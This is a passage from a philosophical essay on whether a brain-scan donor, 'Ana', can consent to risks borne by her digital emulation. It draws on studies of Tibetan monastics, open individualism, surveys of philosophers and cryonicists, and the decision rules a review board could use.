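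The case for the ban has weak points. Metzinger assumes that preventing suffering is more important than increasing happiness, an assumption many philosophers reject. His point about incalculable risks also doesn't apply to Ana, because we stipulated her odds. It does apply to a real first donor, because no laboratory could honestly provide a table of odds like hers.

### Tibetan monastics and the fear of death

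Buddhists have long taught that we fear death because we believe in a self, and that giving up this belief will make us less afraid and more generous. Parfit also expected that giving it up would change our attitudes. In *Death and the Self* (2018), Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues tested the idea on Tibetan monastics in India, lay Tibetans, Bhutanese Buddhists, Indian Hindus and Americans. They also asked 30 Buddhist scholars how a good Buddhist *ought* to answer some of the questions.

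To measure belief in a lasting self, researchers asked 520 people, including Americans and monastics, how connected they expected to be to themselves in a week, a year and five years, on a scale from 0 to 100. The Americans averaged 78.7 and the monastics 6.1, and every monastic answered zero for the five-year question. Participants also rated their agreement with two statements about an unchanging core self. On a separate checklist, 95% of the monastics said the absence of a lasting self helped them cope with death.

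The researchers then gave 1,585 people, including 300 monastics, a questionnaire about what would frighten them if they were to die in a year. Four of the items concerned the destruction of the self.

For the last task, 1,181 Americans, Hindus and monastics imagined that they had six months to live. They could take a single dose of medicine and gain another six months, or give it to a stranger with the same disease. They made this choice ten times, with the stranger's gain ranging from a month or less to more than five years.

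| Group | Belief in a core self (1–7) | Fear of self-annihilation (1–7) | Never gave up the medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan monastics | 1.71 | 5.74 | 72.1% |
| Lay Tibetans | 3.11 | 3.04 | Not asked |
| Bhutanese Buddhists | 2.99 | 3.63 | Not asked |
| Indian Hindus | 5.38 | 3.27 | 34.3% |
| Christian Americans | 5.45 (all Americans) | 3.11 | 25.7% |
| Nonreligious Americans | 5.45 (all Americans) | 3.33 | 31.2% |

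The scholars' ideal Buddhist scored only 2.23 for fear of self-annihilation. The monastics, who denied the self most firmly, were the most afraid of losing it. Their overall fear of death was not unusually high, and they believed in an afterlife as much as the other religious groups did. In the medicine task, most of the monastics kept the dose even when it would have extended the stranger's life by more than five years.

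Nichols and colleagues suspect that the monastics sincerely accept the doctrine but still feel that they are the people who had their past experiences, because memory and anticipation produce that feeling in everyone. Tibetan philosophers similarly hold that reflection can remove a belief in the self that came from philosophy or religion, but only long meditation can remove the innate sense of one. None of the participants were long-term meditators, so the study doesn't show how such people would respond.

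The study also drew its monastics from one Buddhist tradition, and the choice about medicine was hypothetical. The monastics may have answered more honestly than the other participants, or they may have thought that they could do more good with six months than a random stranger could with five years. Nichols and colleagues see no good reason to believe the first explanation and think future studies should test the second.

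These results give reason not to predict a donor's reactions from her philosophy, although nobody asked the participants about emulation and their fear is not evidence that selves exist. Ana may sincerely say that no one will be there to suffer and still be terrified when the technicians arrive. A faithful emulation would wake up with the same belief and the same capacity for terror. Before relying on what she says, the laboratory could ask whether she would still sign if she expected to feel the emulation's distress herself. If she wouldn't, her belief has led her to accept a risk for the emulation that she would refuse for herself.

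### One subject everywhere

Open individualism also rejects the boundary between Ana and the emulation, but it accepts that there is a subject of experience and holds that there is only one. Daniel Kolak, who defends the view in *I am you* (2004), argues that we are all the same person. On this view, the emulation is certainly Ana, however badly the scan goes, and so are the technician and the reader.

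Arnold Zuboff, a philosopher at University College London, calls his version universalism. According to Closer To Truth's *Zuboff’s Universalism*, he thinks an experience is mine because of its immediacy, the first-person way in which it is present. All experience has this quality, so all experience is mine. On his view, we seem separate only because one brain's contents are cut off from another's.

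In one of Zuboff's arguments, you and an exact duplicate lie unconscious while surgeons swap small pieces of your bodies until they have exchanged everything. No single swap seems to move you across the room, yet by the end you and the duplicate seem to have changed places. Zuboff concludes that you were in both places all along. Parfit would say instead that the question of where you wake up may be empty.

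Zuboff's best-known argument is about probability. If you woke in a hotel full of sleepers, knowing that the staff had woken either everyone or one guest chosen at random, you should infer that they had probably woken everyone. He argues that, on the ordinary view, your existence took the same kind of luck as being the one guest woken. A particular sperm cell, out of some 200 million, had to reach the egg at your conception and at the conception of every ancestor. For just three conceptions, the odds are one in 8 septillion (8 × 10²⁴). No luck was needed if any conscious being would have been you.

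Closer To Truth raises, with some hesitation, the obvious objection that only people who exist can wonder about their luck. Zuboff answers that, likewise, only a guest who has woken up can reason about the hotel, and that the reasoning is still good. A better objection is that the guests already existed, asleep in their rooms, before anyone chose whom to wake. Unless we assume that people somehow wait to be conceived, there was no earlier *you* who might have missed out.

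Even if the view is true, it supports far more than Ana needs. If there is only one subject, every risk that anyone imposes is self-regarding. If the consent of the person at risk is also enough, a surgeon could operate on an unwilling patient by giving his own consent. In *Moral borders* (2004), Kolak writes that the ordinary idea of a person protects us in such cases, since someone who kills you for your seat on a park bench infringes your rights. If he is you, he could claim that he was willing to lose the life he took.

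The same reasoning would also forbid everything, because the patient's refusal belongs to the one subject as much as the surgeon's consent does. That subject agrees and refuses at the same time, as Rothblatt's original and mindclone did. Kolak presents his theory as a foundation for global ethics, and it is easier to read as a reason to be kind than as a licence to harm others, since I should want to prevent a stranger's pain if it is mine.

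An open individualist who wants to keep the rule against assault could break the tie as with the mindclone, by following the answer given where the pain will be felt. Ana's signature then can't override an emulation's refusal, even if she and the emulation are one subject.

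## A review board that does not know which theory is true

Ana now applies to a hospital's review board for a destructive scan followed by one emulation. The board has the odds from her hundred runs and knows that theories of identity disagree about who would bear the risks. It can't wait for philosophers to settle the dispute, because if Ana is dying, delaying the decision amounts to refusing her.

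### How opinion divides

In late 2020, 1,785 academic philosophers, 23% of those invited, completed the PhilPapers Survey of philosophical opinion. On personal identity, 43.7% accepted or leaned towards a psychological view, 19.1% a biological view such as animalism, and 14.9% a further-fact view. Another 26.6% gave some other answer. (People could choose more than one.)

Two of the survey's cases are close to Ana's. PhilPeople's *Survey questions* lists one as "Teletransporter (new matter): death or survival?" The other is the same question about mind uploading, explained as "brain replaced by digital emulation".

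People who work on biostasis, the preservation of the dying for later revival, are more optimistic. In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) asked 22 of them whether an optimal emulation would be a genuine revival for them, with continuity of experience. Those with no interest in biostasis for themselves answered for someone they knew who had signed up, so some of the answers may be guesses. McKenzie and colleagues recruited through a conference and professional networks, and acknowledge that people who choose this work are likely to be optimistic about it.

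| Case | Who answered | Survival or revival | Death or no revival | Other or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teletransporter | 1,576 philosophers | 35.2% | 40.1% | 24.8% |
| Mind uploading | 1,017 philosophers | 27.5% | 54.2% | 18.4% |
| Optimal brain emulation | 22 biostasis practitioners | 73% | 23% | 5% |

Even cryonicists are split. Max Marty surveyed 244 of them in 2022, largely through online cryonics communities, according to Cryonics Society's *13 Surprising Things We've Learned About Cryonicists*. Frozen Futures' *The Cryonics Survey of 2022, part 2* reports that about half said a digital copy made by a destructive scan would be "you" in the ways that mattered to them. In the same survey, 43% said they would care as much about their uploaded self in 200 years as about themselves today. Marty found this baffling and wondered whether they would really accept a 1% chance of dying today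 as readily as a 1% chance of that simulated person dying.

These figures probably overstate support for the view that an emulation is a new person. The philosophers' question didn't say the emulation would be conscious, and in the same survey only 39.2% accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems will be conscious. A philosopher who thinks an emulation would feel nothing will answer "death", but on that view nobody bears the risk of distress. About 45% of Marty's cryonicists thought that only organic systems can be conscious, so the same doubt could explain many of their answers.

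### Derek on Venus and Mars

Philosophers usually assume that one person can't be in two places at once. In *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many*, Weaver and Turri ran six online experiments with 656 US residents to test whether ordinary people agree. In the first, a man called Derek activates a teletransporter on Earth. One figure steps out on Venus and hugs Derek's wife, and another steps out on Mars and hugs his mother. When participants chose the best description of the story, 70% said that Derek hugged both women. In the second experiment, surgeons put half of Derek's brain into each of two new bodies, and 73% said that he hugged both.

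People may not have wanted the wife or the mother to lose Derek, so in the third experiment the travellers collected either clothes or children Derek had left on the two planets. Which they collected made no difference. In later experiments the travellers stayed for a second, an hour or a week, or one gained five pounds while the other lost five. In each of these three experiments, between 77% and 80% said that Derek had collected both things. The last experiment used shorter stories with exact times. When there were two travellers, 88% agreed that the same person had collected both garments, compared with 8% when there was only one traveller.

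"Same person" can be ambiguous. *One—But Not the Same* points out that we might doubt whether an old man is the "same person" he was as a boy and still tell a story about one individual. But Weaver and Turri also asked where Derek was, without using that phrase. In each of the last four experiments, at least 77% of participants said he was on both planets.

So a board that wanted to follow common opinion might conclude that Ana could be both the woman at home and the emulation. But in none of the stories was one Derek in agony while the other was comfortable, so they don't show whether people would let one agree to the other's pain.

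This research also doesn't show who the emulation would be. Weaver and Turri studied the concept that people use, which may not fit the facts even if it is widely shared. Philosophers have at least studied the arguments, but the 2020 survey's organisers thought it unclear whether philosophy tends to converge on the truth. The practitioners are experts in preserving brains, but that doesn't make them experts on identity.

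Attitudes to uploading also depend on things that have nothing to do with identity. *Study on what makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology* (Kaj_Sotala, 2018) describes four studies with 952 participants. People with greater sexual disgust sensitivity were more inclined to condemn uploading, and people anxious about death were more accepting of it. Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,007 people and found the least moral approval among those who believed in a soul or an afterlife and felt strongly that their existence mattered. Unlike disgust, a belief in souls is at least relevant to whether Ana would survive.

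### Following the donor's theory

The board could apply Ana's own theory. If she believes that continuity, whatever its cause, is enough for survival, the board would treat a faithful emulation as Ana and accept her signature. The board still might not approve her whole application, because her theory may imply that a badly altered emulation is someone else.

Suppose that Ben, an animalist, applies on the same day with the same odds. On his theory the emulation would be a new person, so the board would have to protect it from risks that Ben has no authority to accept. Ana's emulation and Ben's would be equally likely to suffer, but only Ben's would get this protection, because of what Ben believes. Donors would also soon learn to profess whichever theory made approval easier.

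### Weighting the theories

Under a second rule, the board gives each theory a probability and works out who is likely to suffer. Suppose the board thinks there is a 50% chance that a faithful emulation is Ana and a 10% chance that an altered one is. Of her 20 distressed runs, 2 are faithful and 18 are altered. The expected number of runs in which someone other than Ana suffers is (2 × 0.5) + (18 × 0.9) = 17.2, so 86% of the expected distress falls on someone who did not consent.

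To see how far this depends on the board's guesses, let *f* be the chance that a faithful emulation is Ana and *a* the chance that an altered one is. The share that falls on someone else is then 1 − 0.1*f* − 0.9*a*:

| Chance that a faithful emulation is Ana | Chance that an altered one is Ana | Share of expected distress on someone else |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 91% |
| 27.5% | 10% | 88% |
| 50% | 10% | 86% |
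| 73% | 10% | 84% |
| 100% | 10% | 81% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 90% | 14% |

The second and fourth rows treat the shares of philosophers and practitioners who believe in survival as probabilities. They aren't probabilities, but using them this way shows how little the dispute about faithful emulations matters here. The chance for altered emulations counts nine times as much, and none of the surveys asked about them. *On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments* reports experiments suggesting that people require very little for someone to survive. If people are right about this, the board's 10% for altered emulations may be much too low. But if the board kept its 50% for faithful emulations, most of the expected distress would fall on Ana only if altered emulations had a better than even chance of being her.

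The board's original weights also imply that Ana survives in (70 × 0.5) + (30 × 0.1) = 38 of her hundred runs. Before she signs, she should know that the scan is, by the board's estimate, more likely than not to kill her.

An obvious objection is that consent can't be averaged, because a person either gave it or didn't. Suppose two patients called Maria Silva are waiting for the same operation, and only one has signed the consent form. A surgeon who doesn't know which of them is on the table doesn't have half of the consent required. Similarly, a 14% chance that the sufferer is Ana doesn't give the laboratory 14% of the consent it needs.

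Whether the surgeon may operate still depends partly on probability. No surgeon is completely certain that a signature is genuine, and it isn't reckless to operate when the doubt is tiny. The board could likewise use its probabilities to judge whether it is sure enough that the person at risk has agreed, and require more certainty when the possible harm is worse. Even without an exact threshold, the board can tell that a 14% probability of agreement is too low.

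By using these weights, the board also assumes that the question of identity has an answer. Practical Ethics' *Would You Survive Brain Twinning?* considers a proposal to connect each half of a patient's brain to an artificial half and then join the artificial halves into a digital mind. It compares this to an early embryo splitting into twins, and its answer to whether the embryo survives is "Maybe. Yes, and also no." If the same is true of Ana, the board's 50% can't be the chance that the emulation is her. According to McKenzie and colleagues, 7.5% of philosophers thought there was no fact of the matter about the teletransporter. The board could give this possibility its own probability, but it should then treat it as a case without consent, because Ana's signature isn't enough when there is no fact about whether she is the one in pain.

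### Protecting a possible new person

The third rule is to treat the emulation as a new person unless the board is nearly certain that it isn't one. The two possible mistakes harm different people, and they are not equally bad. If the board treats the emulation as a new person when it is really Ana, it has restricted her freedom and may have deprived her of years of life. If it accepts Ana's consent and the emulation is someone else, it has let a laboratory expose that person to severe distress that only Ana agreed to.

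Chomanski's way of reasoning about such questions would suit a board. He avoids general moral theories because they are too controversial, and argues from particular cases on which nearly everyone agrees. Most people would agree that, outside an emergency, a doctor who can't tell whether a patient has consented to a dangerous experiment should not carry it out.

Taken literally, though, this rule forbids too much. Someone could hold that a person ends whenever consciousness stops, so whoever wakes from an anaesthetic is a new person. If the mere possibility that this is true were enough, surgeons would have to stop using anaesthetics. The board therefore has to ignore far-fetched theories. The surveys can help identify them, even though they can't show which theory is true. More than half of the philosophers who answered chose the view that uploading is death, so no board could reasonably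 dismiss it as far-fetched, even allowing for those who doubted that the emulation would be conscious.

The board can sometimes approve creating an emulation even if it treats the emulation as a new person. If engineers learned to avoid creating altered emulations, only the 3% risk for faithful ones would remain. The board could then ask, as a guardian would, whether the emulation's own prospects justified that risk. If they did, the board could approve the run without deciding whether the emulation was the donor or a new person.

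### Asking the emulation afterwards

If the emulation approved once it was running, that would give the board no reason to move from 50%. One of McKenzie and colleagues' respondents observed that a faithful emulation of an enthusiast would remain enthusiastic simply because it was faithful. Ana's emulation would approve whether it was Ana or a new person, just as it would say it was Ana in either case.

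Even if an emulation's approval after waking counts as consent from then on, the emulation will already have run the risk of waking up in distress. If a friend bets your savings without asking and wins, you may be delighted, but he still had no right to bet them. The board also has to decide before the emulation exists, so it can only predict approval. A prediction that most faithful emulations would be glad to exist is evidence about their interests that a guardian should take into account.

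Approval is least informative about the emulations that suffer most. Suppose all 80 emulations without severe distress approve, the 2 faithful ones in severe distress object, and the 18 altered ones in severe distress are too confused to answer. The laboratory could truthfully report that 98% of the emulations that answered were in favour, although 20 of the 100 were in severe distress. An operator who can edit an emulation could also make it approve.

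The same respondent added that an emulation of someone with philosophical doubts would probably be unhappy to learn what it was running on, unless the donor had come to terms with the possibility. Ben's emulation might wake up convinced that Ben was dead and that it was not the man his widow had married. So a donor's theory can affect how an emulation fares even if the theory gives the donor no authority over the risk. Under any of the three rules, the board would have some reason to prefer Ana to Ben.

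### The case for deferring to Ana

Competent adults already risk their lives on contested beliefs about their own survival. A Jehovah's Witness may refuse a blood transfusion and die, trusting in resurrection. Doctors who think this belief is false still respect the refusal, and no hospital first reviews whether the belief is true. If the board refused Ana because most of its members were animalists, it would be imposing their metaphysics on her.

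A hospital in Germany has already let a patient act on a hope like Ana's. *Organ donation and brain preservation after assisted dying* (German, Grotemeyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a woman in her early fifties with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal disease that gradually paralyses the body. Her doctors offered her three choices: no brain donation, donation for research that would destroy the tissue, or long-term preservation of the brain. They told her of speculation that it might be possible in the distant future to read out her memories or restore brain function, and that the consequences were "currently not foreseeable". She chose preservation. She later arranged an assisted suicide herself, and the hospital removed and preserved her brain under a protocol that its ethics board had approved. The paper does not report that she had to defend a theory of identity.

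The law in Germany also gives great weight to such choices. In a 2020 judgment that German and colleagues quote, the Federal Constitutional Court held that the right to end one's life with help is not limited to the seriously ill, and that the state may not aim to treat a free decision to do so as inferior.

Many doctors would defer to patients who choose brain preservation, even if they doubt revival will be possible. *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2026) surveyed 334 US physicians. Their median estimate was a 25.5% chance that even an ideally preserved brain would keep enough information for revival to be possible. Yet 58.1% agreed that helping a terminally ill patient access preservation could be part of compassionate care, and 20.1% disagreed. When a patient had chosen both assisted dying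 and preservation, 44.3% would make it legal to start preserving the unconscious patient before the heart stopped, and 28.8% were opposed. The public may be more permissive. In *Swiss public attitudes to human cryopreservation*, 86.7% of 249 respondents considered cryopreservation a personal choice if professionals did it to a high standard.

Refusing Ana could also be a terrible mistake. Hayworth (2010), in *Killed by bad philosophy*, argues that preserving the brain and uploading the mind is a cure for death, and that people who reject it on philosophical grounds are making a fatal error. If he is right and Ana is dying, the board would be letting her die because of its own error. Even by the board's weights, she has a 38% chance of surviving, and a patient with no other treatment might reasonably take that chance.

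But these precedents all concern what happens to the person who chooses. If the Jehovah's Witness is wrong about resurrection, nobody else goes without blood. The German patient's brain is in storage, where it can't suffer. If Ana is wrong, she dies and somebody else faces the risk of distress. Courts do order transfusions for the children of Jehovah's Witnesses, even when the parents sincerely believe refusing is best for the child.

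Ana could answer that everyone agrees a child is a second person, whereas the board is only guessing that her emulation would be one. She could add that public bodies should stay neutral on such questions. Neutrality is a good reason not to forbid her beliefs or call them irrational. But she is asking the laboratory to run an emulation, and a board that approved the run on her signature alone would be relying on her theory rather than staying neutral.

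If she is dying, the board could instead have her brain preserved after her death, as the German hospital did for its patient, and leave the decision about an emulation to a later board. If the preservation was good enough, she would keep whatever chance of survival she has under her theory. Better modelling might have made altered emulations rare by the time the later board decides.
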